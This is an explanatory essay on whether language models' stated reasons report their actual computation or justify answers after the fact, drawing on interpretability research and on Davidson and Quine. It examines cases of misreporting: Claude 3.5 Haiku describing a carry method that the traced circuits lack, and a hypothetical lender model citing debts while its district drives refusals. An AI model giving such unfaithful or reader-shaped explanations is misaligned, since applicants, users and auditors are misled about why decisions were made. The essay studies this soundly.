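# Interpreting a language model's stated reasons: indeterminacy and evidence

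## What a language model's stated reasons are

A language model is a computer program that continues text. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on language models, and people ask them to explain their answers, such as why they suggested a diagnosis, why they wrote a line of code, or how they got a number. They nearly always give a fluent explanation. A stated reason is any text that gives, or appears to give, a model's reason for an output.

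People disagree about whether a language model's stated reasons report the process that led to its answer or make a case for the answer after the model has reached it. A true report gives the operative reason, the consideration that in fact led to the output. A case for the answer needs only a justifying reason, a consideration that supports the output whether or not it led to it. When a person explains a decision, the operative and justifying reasons often coincide, and listeners seldom ask which one they are getting. The way a language model produces text gives readers a reason to ask which one the model has stated.

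### How a model produces text

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words, fragments of words or special characters. To produce the next token, it turns the text so far into vectors (long lists of numbers), one for each position, and passes them through a stack of layers. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) describes the two main components of a transformer, the standard design. Attention layers move information between positions in the text, and multi-layer perceptrons process the information at each position with collections of artificial neurons. The vector that the network computes at a given layer and position is called an activation. The final activation yields a probability for every possible next token. The system draws one token using these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again. A setting called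 the sampling temperature controls how random the draw is. The model produces all its text this way, including its explanations.

The network learns the calculations inside its layers during training; nobody programs them. Developers first pretrain it on a very large amount of mostly human writing, adjusting its internal numbers to give a higher probability to the token that actually comes next. They then train it further by reward, often with a second model that scores outputs, so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more common. Chris Olah, who leads interpretability research at Anthropic, addressed the popular phrase "just predicting the next word" in a comment that a reader copied into the LessWrong discussion of *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*. He wrote that later training has a different objective from pretraining, but the model still generates one word at a time. His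 example was a question whose answer is "an astronomer". To choose "an" over "a", the network has to have the noun ready before it writes the article. A lot of computation can therefore happen between one token and the next without appearing in the text.

In pretraining, a language model learns from human writing, which is full of people explaining how they did a sum or why they took a job, so it can produce similar explanations on almost any subject. Later training that rewards finished explanations favours the ones the grader likes. In this basic form, neither stage compares the explanation with the calculation it is supposed to describe.

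### Three kinds of stated reason

Stated reasons differ in when the model writes them, and that limits what they can have caused and what can have caused them.

A chain of thought is the reasoning text a model writes before its final answer. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) note in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* that it can come from an explicit instruction to think step by step, or from rewards and examples that favour doing so. It can help cause the answer, because every token the model writes becomes input for the tokens after it. In *Opening the Black Box*, Pan, Liang and colleagues (2026) survey research on why writing out steps helps. The number of layers limits how many successive steps a network can perform inside its activations. Written steps get round this limit by serving as external memory, and some attention components use "Step 4" to produce "Step 5". But a chain of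 thought can also have no effect on the answer, since a model may favour an answer from the start and write steps that lead up to it.

An after-the-fact explanation answers a question about an output the model has already produced, so it cannot have caused that output. Sarkar (2024), in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, argued that the earlier computation could not have caused the explanation in any useful sense either. Producing the explanation is simply another execution of the model, he wrote, and if facts about the earlier execution are not accessible to it, the explanation cannot reflect them, "accurately or otherwise". The argument depends on that condition, which may not hold. Attention layers carry information forward from earlier positions, including the position at which the network worked out the answer, so some trace of that work may be available when the model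 explains itself. Whether the model uses the trace is an empirical question.

A model's answers to questions about its own states may not be about any single output. In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, Comșa and Shanahan (2025) call such an answer introspective if it accurately describes an internal state or mechanism and a causal process links that state or mechanism to the answer. A lucky guess isn't introspective under this definition because it lacks that causal link.

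Comșa and Shanahan asked Gemini 1.5 Pro for a short poem about elephants and a description of its creative process. The model described brainstorming, imagery and revision, and claimed to have read the poem aloud several times. It cannot read aloud, and they attribute the whole description to mimicry of human self-reports. The description is also an after-the-fact explanation of the poem, so the kinds overlap. They then asked Gemini 1.0 Pro whether its sampling temperature was high or low. At a low setting, the model answered "relatively low" and cited the consistency of its recent responses. At a high setting, it did not answer the same prompt accurately. When the model does answer correctly, they accept this as a minimal form of introspection, because the temperature affects the text already written and that text affects the answer.

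### The case of 36 + 59

The best-known comparison between a model's stated reason and the computation behind its answer involves addition. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model released in October 2024, to give 36 + 59 in one word. It answered 95. When asked to explain briefly how it got that, it replied that it had added the ones, 6 and 9, to make 15, carried the 1, and added the tens, 3 + 5 + 1, to make 9. This is the method schools teach. The one-word limit left no room for a chain of thought, so any carrying would have happened inside the network.

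Using a more readable approximation of the network, the researchers traced which internal components had promoted the output 95 and found two parallel routes. One estimates the rough size of the sum. Components that respond to adding something near 57 feed into a component for adding something near 36 to something near 60, which promotes "the sum is near 92". The other route fixes the last digit. It relies on what the researchers call a lookup table, in effect a memorised entry that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Neither route yields the sum alone, but together they give 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92.

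In the companion paper *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) divide the computation a little more finely, into low-precision, moderate-precision and last-digit routes, and test this account by suppressing components of the network. When they suppressed the components for the final 6, the model confidently output 98, keeping the tens digit but changing the last digit to the one that 9 + 9 would give. Suppressing the components for the final 9 produced 91, although the same logic predicts 92, and they warn against relying on such figures. Suppressing the rough-size components disrupted the estimate but not the last-digit route. The researchers describe the whole computation as heuristics "rather than a coherent procedural program".

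Other models may add differently. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for methods that look inside networks, includes a search for a separate "carry the one" variable in a Llama model. The search seemed to succeed only on examples where the carry always went together with the tens digit of the answer, and it failed completely on examples that broke this link. For Qwen3-4B, the evidence leans toward a separate carry. In *The Shape of Addition* (2026), small classifiers trained on the model's activations recover both the digit sums and the carry from one column to the next, which shows that the information is present but not that the model uses it.

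A model's mistakes are also ambiguous evidence of how it adds. According to *AI-rithmetic* (2026), 87.9% of Claude Opus 4.1's addition errors fit one of two slips in the school method, either shifting one number's digits sideways or getting a carry wrong when a column adds up to 9 or 10. But a rough estimate that landed just on the wrong side of a multiple of ten would give the same wrong digit as a carrying error. The finding of parallel routes is about how Haiku adds two-digit numbers, and other language models may work differently.

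We can be reasonably sure of several things about Haiku's explanation. It came after the answer, its arithmetic is right, and its method gives 95. One part of it corresponds to a step inside the network, which combined a 6 with a 9 to get a final 5. The researchers found no counterpart to the carried 1 or the tens column in the routes they traced.

The origin of the explanation is less clear, because the trace ran backwards from the token 95, not from the word "carried". Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) sensibly suggests that the model may have learned to explain arithmetic by simulating explanations people had written, and to do arithmetic separately, without such hints.

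The model's reply can be read as a misreport of its computation or as a justification of its answer. The first reading is the obvious one, because the question was how the model had got the answer and the reply is in the first person and the past tense. Taken literally, the reply recounts events that, as far as the trace shows, did not occur. But people who explain a sum often set out working that would convince the listener, and Sarkar himself observes that human explanations rarely describe psychological mechanisms and can serve to justify. Read as a justification, the reply correctly states a method that justifies 95. The past tense does little to decide between the two readings, because people also say "I added the ones" when they demonstrate a method, and a model trained on their writing would use the phrase for either purpose.

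Barez and colleagues take a position in between, classing the case among "latent shortcuts", where the text leaves out part of the real route, and describing such text as "lossy, not false". This seems too lenient. The reply leaves out the estimate of rough size, but it also adds a carry, which a summary that merely lost detail would not do. They also discuss the reply as a chain of thought and require the conclusion to depend causally on the stated reasoning, but the model wrote the reply after the answer, so it could not have met that requirement. These options are not exhaustive, since a stated reason may be a report, a justification, working, imitation or presentation.

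### Faithful and plausible explanations

Researchers usually discuss such cases using the terms "faithful" and "plausible". *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) sets out the distinction and credits it to earlier work by Herman and by Wiegreffe and Pinter. An explanation is faithful if it correctly describes what produced the output, and plausible if a human reader finds it convincing, whether or not it is faithful. Haiku's account of carrying the one is highly plausible but largely unfaithful.

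Jacovi and Goldberg warn against confusing plausible explanations with faithful ones. They give the example of a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing explanation, and takes the explanation for the model's actual reasoning. In that setting, a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome. They also argue that people cannot assess faithfulness by reading an explanation, since anyone who already understood the model would not need one. An explanation's usefulness does not establish its faithfulness either. They imagine a system that highlights random content words whenever its answer is right and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. Users would make better decisions with these highlights but learn nothing about how the system reached its answers.

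Matching behaviour is also an unreliable guide to how models reason. Jacovi and Goldberg found that existing tests of faithfulness rely on several assumptions, including that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. Addition casts doubt on this assumption, because a program that carries the one and a network that combines an estimate with a last digit can both answer 95, and agree on any number of other sums, by different processes.

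They proposed treating faithfulness as a matter of degree, because any explanation short enough to read simplifies the process, which makes some mismatch inevitable. In the sum, for example, the 6 + 9 in Haiku's reply is closer to the traced computation than the carry is. A low score doesn't establish that the reply was a failed report, because faithfulness compares a text with a process whatever the text is for. A proof in a geometry textbook is seldom faithful to the way its author discovered the theorem, but that doesn't make it a misreport.

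### Underdetermination and indeterminacy

There are two different reasons one might be unable to say what Haiku's reply is. The first is underdetermination, which means that the available evidence fits several incompatible hypotheses, though there may be a fact about which is true. The second is indeterminacy, which means that even all the facts, including undiscovered ones, fit several incompatible interpretations, so none is uniquely correct.

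The published trace doesn't show whether the addition routes contributed to the explanation, because it covers only the answer. The model may have written the explanation using only the visible question, the visible 95 and its habits of explaining sums, or the "6 + 9" may have drawn on the lookup that had fixed the last digit. The trace underdetermines which hypothesis is true, but the network performed one definite computation when it wrote the explanation. An experimenter could disturb the last-digit route, hold the visible 95 fixed, and see whether the explanation changed.

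If someone did all this and found no connection, one interpreter could still call the reply a false report of a computation, while another called it a correct justification of 95. They would agree about every activation and every sentence in the training data, but some further fact might favour one interpretation. For example, when asked whether it was describing its computation or showing why the answer is correct, the model might reliably withdraw the claim about carrying, however the question was worded. If a fact like that did favour one interpretation, the choice between them was only underdetermined by the earlier evidence. Indeterminacy means that no fact of any kind would favour either one. Even then, some interpretations would be wrong, since no fact about the model supports reading the reply as a remark about the weather.

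A shortage of evidence is therefore not an argument for indeterminacy. More measurement can resolve underdetermination, but indeterminacy is a claim about all the facts, which nobody can collect, so the case for it has to rest on a philosophical argument about what fixes the meaning of words and the content of beliefs. When prompts, tests of self-knowledge and measurements inside the network fail to single out one reading of any stated reason, either researchers haven't yet found the fact that would decide between the readings, or there is no such fact.

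## What the same explanation could be

A stated reason, read as a report, is a claim about what happened when the model answered. Philosophers worked out much of what such a claim involves long before anyone asked a language model for its reasons.

### What a report of a reason must do

The usual starting point is "Actions, Reasons, and Causes", a 1963 paper by the American philosopher Donald Davidson that opens his collection *Essays on Actions and Events* (2001). Davidson thought that the reason for which someone acts is also a cause of the action. Many philosophers at the time held that a reason explains an action by making sense of it, not by causing it. On Davidson's account, someone who acts for a reason has a favourable attitude to actions of some kind and believes that this action is of that kind. He called this pair the primary reason. It explains an action only under some descriptions.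 Suppose a man flips a switch because he wants to light the room and believes that the switch will do it, and he unknowingly alerts a prowler. He has performed a single action, but his primary reason explains only why he flipped the switch, not why he alerted the prowler.

Davidson's main argument starts from the fact that a person can have a reason for doing something, and do it, without that being the reason why she did it. Suppose a manager dislikes an employee, knows he has been stealing, and fires him. The theft makes the firing reasonable whether or not it was why she fired him, so the support a reason gives an action can't be what makes it the reason she acted on. Davidson saw no good way to account for the "because" in "she fired him because he stole" except as the ordinary causal one.

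Davidson's opponents thought that a reason explains an action by placing it in a familiar pattern. In an example from A. I. Melden, a driver raises his arm to signal a turn, and calling the movement a signal makes it intelligible. Davidson agreed. But a driver who has a reason to signal may raise his arm for some other purpose, so calling the movement a signal explains it only if he raised his arm in order to signal. The explanation therefore still relies on a connection between the reason and the action, which the pattern was supposed to replace.

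This shows that justification leaves something out, but it's less clear that only a cause can supply what's missing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on action traces the most important rival to causal theories to Elizabeth Anscombe's account of practical knowledge, which is roughly the knowledge people have of what they are doing without observing themselves. Other philosophers hold that the intention accompanying an action determines which reason the person acted for. Neither approach helps much with a language model, because both assume an agent with intentions, and whether a model has any is part of the dispute.

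A causal link isn't enough either, as Davidson later showed with an example quoted in *On deviant causal chains* (2009). A climber wants to be rid of the weight and danger of holding another man on a rope, and knows that loosening his grip would do it. The thought so unnerves him that his grip loosens. His desire and belief caused his grip to loosen and were a reason to loosen it, but he didn't let go for that reason. Philosophers call this a deviant causal chain. Bill Brewer says the problem is that the climber's letting go does not depend on his reasons "in the right way". Philosophers haven't agreed on what the right way is. Davidson thought it hopeless to look for an account of it, and Geert Keil defends that view in *What Do Deviant Causal Chains Deviate From?*. In the introduction to his collection, Davidson concedes that one of the later essays contradicts a 1963 footnote in which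 he had looked forward to stating sufficient conditions for acting intentionally.

A language model can also reach its answer by a deviant route. Imagine a lender whose model reads an application from a woman who earns $4,000 a month and pays $1,900 of it on existing debts. The model writes, "Her debt payments are too high for her income, so I am rejecting this application," and then "Rejected". Suppose the figure 1,900 did cause the refusal, but only because those digits often appeared near refusals in the training data. An applicant who paid $1,900 out of $40,000 would then get the same answer, because the size of the payments relative to income played no part. Testing other amounts would expose this problem, but it wouldn't give us a general definition of the right way for a reason to cause a decision.

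The debts are the operative reason if the network computes how heavy they are and the result leads to "Rejected". This doesn't require the model to want or believe anything.

A report then has to meet two conditions. The consideration it gives must have led to the output, and must have done so by functioning as a consideration (the truth condition). But a model that cited debts for every refusal would meet this condition whenever debts happened to be the cause. So the text must also depend on the state it describes (the dependence condition). If the district had led to the refusal, the model would have written something else. Comșa and Shanahan's definition of introspection, which rules out lucky guesses, has the same two parts.

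An explanation can also depend on the operative reason only through text the model has already written. Suppose the model had first written "Rejected (affordability)" and then based its explanation on the word in brackets. The explanation would be true, and it would depend on the operative reason, because the model wrote that word because of the heavy debts. But a clerk with the printout could have written the same explanation. Whether to call it a report is partly a matter of choice. If it is one, it's a report from public evidence, which the model is no better placed to make than the clerk.

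Barez and colleagues set a different test for a chain of thought. Each step must matter causally to the conclusion, the conclusion must depend on the reasoning, the text must disclose every critical cause, and the reasoning must be sound. The first two requirements concern the text's effect on the answer, whereas the dependence condition concerns the internal state's effect on the text. A model's report could be true without having helped to produce the answer, just as a witness can give a true account from memory of events she didn't influence. The soundness requirement seems misplaced, because a model that refuses loans on a foolish rule and states that rule has explained itself faithfully. Barez and colleagues grant that a model's own reasoning can be incorrect, yet they call all four requirements jointly necessary.

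### Five readings of one refusal

The lender's record contains only the application, the sentence about debts and the word "Rejected". At least five readings fit it.

The most obvious possibility is that the explanation reports the actual reason for the decision. On this reading, the applicant's heavy debts led to the refusal, and the model wrote about debts for that reason. If the applicant owed almost nothing, both the decision and the explanation should change. If an experimenter altered the network so that the applicant's district caused the refusal, the explanation should be about the district.

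The sentence could also be a justification composed for the answer. On this reading, the network favours "Rejected" from the start, for whatever reason, and then produces a sentence that supports it. The sentence may be accurate, since the applicant's debts do take 47.5% of her income, and a careful human lender might well accept it. But the model would have written the same sentence if the district had been the cause. If an experimenter pushed the network towards "Approved" without changing the application, the model should produce an equally fluent case for approval. As with Haiku's sum, we can't tell from the wording which of the two readings is right. In one of Davidson's examples, "It will soothe your nerves" explains why he is pouring someone a drink and, if true, also justifies pouring it.

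On the working reading, the text carries the computation forward, whatever its words appear to mean. Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *State over Tokens*, explain the idea with a room and a whiteboard. Someone has to solve a problem written on the board, but every ten seconds her memory resets to what it was when she came in, and in each interval she can add only one word. She would write down whatever she needed to carry on. She might leave out most of her calculations, or use abbreviations that an onlooker would misread. A language model is in a similar position, they argue, because the text is the only thing that lasts from one token to the next. (Models do keep some stored activations, but only to save time, since they could recompute them from the text.)

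Their second example is a program that computes the Catalan numbers, a sequence beginning 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42, in which each number is calculated from all the earlier ones. The program needs 1, 1, 2, 5 and 14 to get 42, but hardly anyone would call that list an explanation of how it got 42. Another program might work out two numbers at a time and write only the second. A third might add ten to everything it writes and subtract ten from everything it reads, so that it writes 11, 11, 12, 15, 24. Someone who read those as Catalan numbers would be wrong, but the program would still work. Similarly, the loan sentence might help the network reach "Rejected" through some feature of its wording that has little to do with debt.

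These examples show that working need not be an explanation, but they don't rule it out, because a program could also write its intermediate results in plain English and use the words in their ordinary sense. Levy and colleagues treat it as settled that reasoning text is not a faithful explanation, but they leave open whether language could in principle serve as both working and explanation.

A passage may contribute more or less to a model's answer, and one way to measure its contribution is to run the model many times with and without it. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (Du, Hoyle and colleagues, 2026) defines the advantage of a reasoning step as A = Q − V. Q is the chance that the model reaches its original answer when it continues from the text including the step, and V is the chance when it continues from the text before the step. The paper estimates both from repeated runs, typically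 50 from each point. In one geometry problem, two remarks about checking for errors looked equally important, but one left the chance of the original answer unchanged while the other raised it from about 52% to about 94%. When a step's advantage is low, the model may still need some text to reach its decision. For example, the lender's model might refuse equally often with and without the sentence about debts because it writes another sentence with the same effect when that one is missing.

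The fourth reading is that the model is imitating a loan officer, or some other person or character, by writing what they would say at this point. *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?* (2025) attributes much of the apparent good sense of chatbot answers to imitation. It adds that a person might admit to not knowing, whereas a model often guesses. If someone replaced the lender's decisions with coin tosses and asked for reasons afterwards, an imitating model should give a sensible-sounding reason for every toss. Its reasons should also change with the character. For example, a prompt that describes a cautious, old-fashioned banker might produce a remark about the applicant's short time in her job.

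Sarkar's view is closest to this one. He thinks that even the terms "justification" and "post-hoc rationalisation" imply that a model reflects more than it does, and he describes its explanations as sampled text in the form of justifications. He calls them "exoplanations" because they come from outside the process they seem to explain.

Finally, the sentence could be presentation, meaning that its expected effect on a reader shaped it. In the weak version, training rewarded explanations that readers accepted, and debts are a more acceptable reason than an address. In the strong version, the model has an aim concerning its reader, such as keeping the lender out of trouble. In both versions, the stated reason should vary with the audience. If adding to the prompt that a regulator will read the file changes the reason but not the decision, the expected reader is shaping the explanation.

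The table sets out what each reading predicts when it holds alone.

| Reading | If the prompt changes | If someone edits the sentence before the decision | If someone changes the network's internal state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report | The stated reason follows whatever drove the decision | The decision stays the same | A new cause of the decision brings a new stated reason to match |
| Justification | The stated reason follows the decision and the facts available to support it | The decision stays the same | Reversing the favoured answer reverses the argument, but a new cause of the same answer changes nothing |
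| Working | The change affects the decision mainly by altering the text | The decision can change, though not always as the new words would suggest | Disrupting how the network uses the text disrupts the decision |
| Imitation | The stated reason follows the character and what that character would notice | The decision may change to stay in character | Altering the network's representation of the character alters the reason |
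| Presentation | The stated reason follows the expected reader | The decision stays the same | Altering the network's representation of the reader alters the reason |

Some of these predictions overlap. If someone replaces the sentence about debts with praise for the applicant's steady income, and the model then approves the loan, the sentence may have been helping the model reach its decision. But imitation predicts the same result, because a character who has just praised an applicant would probably approve her. The experimenter could try to distinguish the two explanations by rephrasing the sentence without changing its meaning. A loan officer would not change her decision because of a synonym, so if the model's decision changed, that would suggest the network was using the text in some way a reader can't see.

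A factor's absence from an explanation is also ambiguous. Suppose tests show that the district affects the decision, but the model never mentions it. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) gives two accounts that fit this case. The computation that wrote the explanation may not have used the district at all, as under the justification reading. Or the district may have affected the explanation without being mentioned, as it would if the model were steering the reader away from it. Both would produce the same transcript, so collecting more transcripts of this kind won't show which is correct.

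Asking the model doesn't avoid these problems. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025) found models unreliable at answering questions such as what change to the application would have reversed the decision. Asking for a reason can even change the decision. In a housing experiment described in *Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?* (2026), asking for a rationale before the answer changed between a fifth and more than a third of the models' main choices.

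### Which readings can hold together

An explanation can be both a report of what led to the answer and a justification of it, unless the justification would have been the same whatever had led to the answer. A true report usually justifies the answer at least a little. Davidson noted that, in a thin sense, every reason a person acts on justifies the action, since from her point of view there was something to be said for it. So the fact that a stated reason supports the answer doesn't count against its being a report.

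Working and justification conflict more directly. If the network would have written "Rejected" whatever sentence came before it, the sentence did not help produce the answer. In practice, an answer may be likely but not certain when the model starts writing, and the sentence could then both justify that answer and make it more likely.

A model's written working can help make the reason it states true. Suppose the model is undecided, writes that the debts are too high, and then refuses the loan because of what it has written. The sentence became true because the debts were the operative reason, but they were the operative reason partly because the model wrote it. The sentence meets the truth condition but fails the dependence condition, because the state it describes came later. People do something similar when they make up their minds aloud. Frankish (2024), in *What are large language models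 doing?*, describes how people commit themselves to a sentence and then use it as a premise in later reasoning. Such a sentence is closer to a decision than to a report, but it can still be an accurate explanation of why the loan was refused.

An explanation can be both imitation and report, unless imitation accounts for the whole text. Children learn to give reasons by copying other people, and they can still use the copied phrases to tell the truth. Likewise, a model could have learned the form of the loan sentence from human lenders but fill in "debts" because debts drove its decision. Presentation can also be truthful. If the debts and the district both led to the refusal, a model that mentions only the debts for their effect on the reader still gives a true reason. Its explanation meets the truth condition but not Barez and colleagues' requirement of completeness. A selective report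 is still a report, but a lender who relies on it could miss the most important cause, so it seems worth keeping completeness as a separate requirement.

### What "why did you say that?" asks for

Sarkar's claim that language models cannot explain themselves rests on a strict definition of explanation, which requires a concrete connection to the mechanism behind an output, such as the training data, weights or activations. He thinks presenting anything less as an explanation misleads people. He recalls the New York lawyers who filed a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had made up. One of them had asked ChatGPT whether a case was real, and it had said yes. The exchange shows how readily people treat a second output as a check on the first, though ChatGPT's answer was not quite an explanation, since the lawyer asked whether the case existed and not why the model had cited it. Sarkar proposes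 that systems decline to explain their own behaviour and instead offer arguments for and against their answers.

Choi (2026), in *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence*, answers this kind of criticism without mentioning Sarkar. He agrees that a model's explanation doesn't trace its activations. But he thinks people who ask "why did you say that?" usually want reasons that would, if true, make sense of the answer, rather than such a trace, and that a well-trained model can supply those reasons. He argues that people likewise don't describe their neurons when they explain a remark.

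Choi is right that the question rarely concerns mechanism. Someone who asks the lender's model why it refused a loan doesn't want a list of activations. Choi says the person wants reasons that would make sense of the refusal, but as Davidson argued, reasons the model could have had may not include the one that led to it. Suppose the applicant's district caused the refusal and the model cites her debts. By Choi's standard the explanation is correct, because heavy debts are a sound reason for refusing a loan. But if she pays off her debts and applies again, she will get another refusal because her district hasn't changed.

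"Her debts were too high" is a reason at the level of content, and the claim that it led to the refusal is a causal one. Someone can correctly make that claim without knowing anything about the mechanism, as people did about their own decisions before anyone knew about neurons. So Sarkar asks for too much when he ties explanation to a description of the mechanism. His underlying worry remains, though, because a claim about content is still true or false of what happened, and the model needs some basis for making it. The comparison with people doesn't remove that worry. People's explanations of why they acted are sometimes wrong, but that doesn't make them mere justifications.

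Different people also need different explanations. A trainee who wants to learn how lenders assess risk can use a good justification, whatever caused this refusal. Sarkar makes a similar point about software that writes spreadsheet formulas: explaining the formula is usually more helpful than explaining the model that wrote it. An applicant deciding what to change before she tries again needs the operative reason. An auditor may ask why the model refuses so many people from one district. There may be no reason for that pattern even if there is one for each refusal, just as the man at the light switch had no reason for alerting the prowler.

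### The network and the character

The word "I" in the loan sentence could refer to more than one thing. Frankish asks whether the system that acts is the model in the abstract, a physical copy running on a server, or something that exists only for one chat session. He settles on the physical copy for his own purposes. The word could also refer to a character. The lender's prompt might tell the model that it is Dana, a loan officer with twenty years' experience, and the network would then write what Dana would write.

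In a play, the character's reasons are separate from the actor's. Othello kills Desdemona because he believes that she has been unfaithful, while the actor crosses the stage because the script requires it. Frankish draws a similar line for language models. He argues that a model plays a "chat game", in which it must reply to text in ways that are cooperative by human standards, and that playing this game is the only thing it wants. Instructions can modify the rules, for instance by asking for fiction. When ChatGPT told him that Balzac was married in Berdychiv, it did so, on his account, because it wanted to play the game and believed that this was a suitable move. This is a primary reason in Davidson's sense, since it combines a want and a belief, but it is a reason for writing the sentence rather than a reason that a character gives in it.

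Frankish concludes that a model never asserts, advises or warns. If he's right, the loan sentence cannot be a report in the way a person's statement can. It also cannot be presentation in the strong version, which requires an aim that concerns the reader. The sentence could still meet the two conditions for a report, because neither requires an intention. A fuel gauge can be right, and can depend on the fuel in the tank, without asserting anything. A lender could rely on the model's sentence in the same way.

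Frankish's conclusion may also be too strong. He argues that models have no wish to inform or persuade because they have no needs that communication would serve. But he credits a chess computer, which has no needs either, with a desire to play chess because this is the simplest assumption that predicts its moves. If a model's explanations shifted, across many different prompts, in whatever way kept regulators satisfied, then an aim to satisfy regulators would predict them better than just a desire to chat. Frankish calls his view a default that strong arguments could overturn, and this sort of evidence would support such an argument. He also credits people with a wider range of desires because so much of what they do isn't talk. The chatbot he tested could only produce text, but a model that approves and refuses loans also affects who gets money.

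The comparison with the theatre also breaks down because the applicant is really refused a loan, whereas Desdemona's death is fictional. If a separate scoring program made the decision and the network only wrote the explanation in Dana's voice, Dana's reasons would be fiction about a real event. But the network might reach the decision by working out what an officer like Dana would do about debts of this size. The debts would then be the network's operative reason as well as Dana's, and the sentence about them would be true of both, even though any mention of her twenty years' experience would be true of neither. One way to tell these cases apart is to rewrite Dana as an officer who cares little about debt. If the explanation changes but the decisions don't, the network is using the character only to produce the explanation.

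## Quine's argument that translation is indeterminate

There may be no fact that makes a stated reason a report rather than a justification, but only a general argument about meaning could establish that. The best-known such argument is from the philosopher W. V. Quine. A translation manual, in his sense, systematically pairs one language's sentences with another's. In his 1960 book *Word and Object*, he claimed that two manuals for translating a language into English could both fit everything its speakers are disposed to say, yet give incompatible translations of the same sentences. Quine thought that when two manuals conflict in this way, no fact makes either one correct. In later remarks quoted in *On How to Avoid the Indeterminacy of Translation*, he said his target was the idea that a sentence and its translation share some third thing, a meaning or "proposition".

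### Translating without a dictionary

Quine imagined a linguist trying to translate a language that nobody has translated before, with no interpreter or related language to help her. He called this radical translation. She can observe only how people behave and what is happening around them.

A rabbit runs past and a speaker says "Gavagai". The linguist writes down "Rabbit", or "Lo, a rabbit", as a guess. To test it, she has to ask "Gavagai?" herself in various situations and record the speaker's answers, because waiting for more remarks would tell her too little. Suppose the language has one-word sentences for "Animal", "White" and "Rabbit". A speaker who sees a white rabbit will volunteer only one of them, so she won't learn that he would have agreed to the other two.

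To do that, she needs to recognize when people agree. Suppose they answer her questions with either "Evet" or "Yok". She can repeat a speaker's own remarks back to him, and if he usually replies "Evet", it probably means "yes". She can also reply to people with each word and see which one they take more calmly. If she guesses wrong, her later work will go badly and she can start again.

George (2014), in *Quine's Indeterminacy*, finds a serious weakness here. Quine's evidence consists mainly of assent and dissent, and he required all such evidence to be publicly observable, so he couldn't define assent as inward agreement. He once suggested identifying it with activity in the muscle fibres, but George points out that people can rarely observe that outside an operating theatre. George thinks Quine has no solution.

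If we assume the linguist can recognize the speaker's assent and dissent, she can estimate what Quine called the stimulus meaning of "Gavagai". Its affirmative half is the set of all patterns of sensory stimulation that would prompt the speaker to assent. More exactly, a pattern *s* belongs to it if there is some pattern *s′* such that the speaker would dissent if he received *s′* and heard the question, and would then assent if he received *s* and heard the question again. The negative half is the same with assent and dissent swapped. The definition requires a change of answer to show that *s* prompted the second answer. Someone who agrees all day that his friend is away tracking a giraffe isn't agreeing because of what he sees. Quine wrote of stimulations rather than rabbits because a good fake rabbit would prompt the same answer.

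"Rabbit" is a good translation of the sentence "Gavagai" if the two have roughly the same stimulus meaning. They won't match exactly, because the speakers may, for example, know of a fly that lives near rabbits and assent to "Gavagai" when they see the fly and a movement in the grass. Quine thought that no experiment could separate what the speakers know about the word from what they know about rabbits. This causes little trouble with "Red" or "Rabbit", which he called observation sentences because competent speakers who witness the scene give the same verdict, but a lot with "Bachelor", where the verdict depends on what each speaker knows about the man in view.

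More than thirty years later, in *Pursuit of Truth*, Quine (1992) stopped comparing stimulations between people, since a linguist and a speaker share no nerve endings. Instead, the linguist imagines herself in the speaker's position and asks what she would have said. She judges her translation manual by how smoothly conversation goes when she uses it.

### What a manual adds to the evidence

The linguist can identify some logical words in much the same way. A construction expresses negation if it turns any short sentence that people assent to into one they dissent from, and vice versa. A construction expresses "and" if people assent to the compound exactly when they would assent to each part. She can also identify sentences that people accept whatever happens.

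This leaves most of the language untranslated. To go further, she cuts the utterances she has heard into recurring pieces, treats these as words, and pairs them with English words and constructions. Quine called these pairings analytical hypotheses. They have to agree with the translations she already has, and she avoids any that imply the speakers hold absurd beliefs, a rule philosophers call the principle of charity. With her finished dictionary and grammar, she can translate an unlimited number of sentences, most of which she has never heard and couldn't check against anything in view.

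Suppose she now wants to know what "gavagai" applies to as a word, rather than what it conveys as a sentence. It might apply to rabbits, to undetached parts of rabbits, or to brief stages in the lives of rabbits. Pointing won't help, because anyone who points at a rabbit also points at a part and a stage of one. She could ask whether this gavagai is the same as that one, but she would first need to translate "is the same as". Suppose she picks an expression and uses it to ask about a rabbit before and after it hops across a clearing, and the speaker says yes. If the expression means "is the same as", gavagais are rabbits. If it means "is a stage of the same animal as", his answer fits the view that gavagais are rabbit stages. Further questions wouldn't settle the matter, because she could fit the answers to either view by adjusting her translation of other words.

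### Changing what every word refers to

In *On the Reasons for Indeterminacy of Translation*, Quine (1970) explained that the rabbit example shows only that the reference of a word is open, which he called the inscrutability of terms. The sentence "Gavagai" isn't affected, because "Rabbit", "Rabbit stage" and "Undetached rabbit part" would all prompt assent in the same circumstances. He was correcting the many readers who had taken the example as his proof that translation is indeterminate.

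Quine gave a real example in "Ontological Relativity" (1968). The Japanese for "five oxen" contains a numeral, a noun and a word called a classifier. A translator can attach the classifier to the numeral, so that the noun means "ox", or to the noun, so that the noun means "cattle" in bulk and the phrase becomes "five head of cattle". The noun refers to something different in each case, but the two translations of a whole sentence about five oxen are equivalent.

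Quine generalized the point with what he called a proxy function, a rule that assigns a proxy to every object and never gives two objects the same proxy. Suppose a world contains only three animals: a brown rabbit, a white rabbit and a white fox. "Ash" names the brown rabbit, "Birch" the white rabbit and "Cob" the fox. "Is a rabbit" is true of the two rabbits, and "is white" is true of the white rabbit and the fox.

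Let the proxy function *f* send the brown rabbit to the white rabbit, the white rabbit to the fox, and the fox to the brown rabbit. Reinterpret every word so that it applies to the proxies of whatever it applied to before. "Ash" now names the white rabbit, "Birch" the fox, and "Cob" the brown rabbit. "Is a rabbit" is true of the white rabbit and the fox, and "is white" is true of the fox and the brown rabbit.

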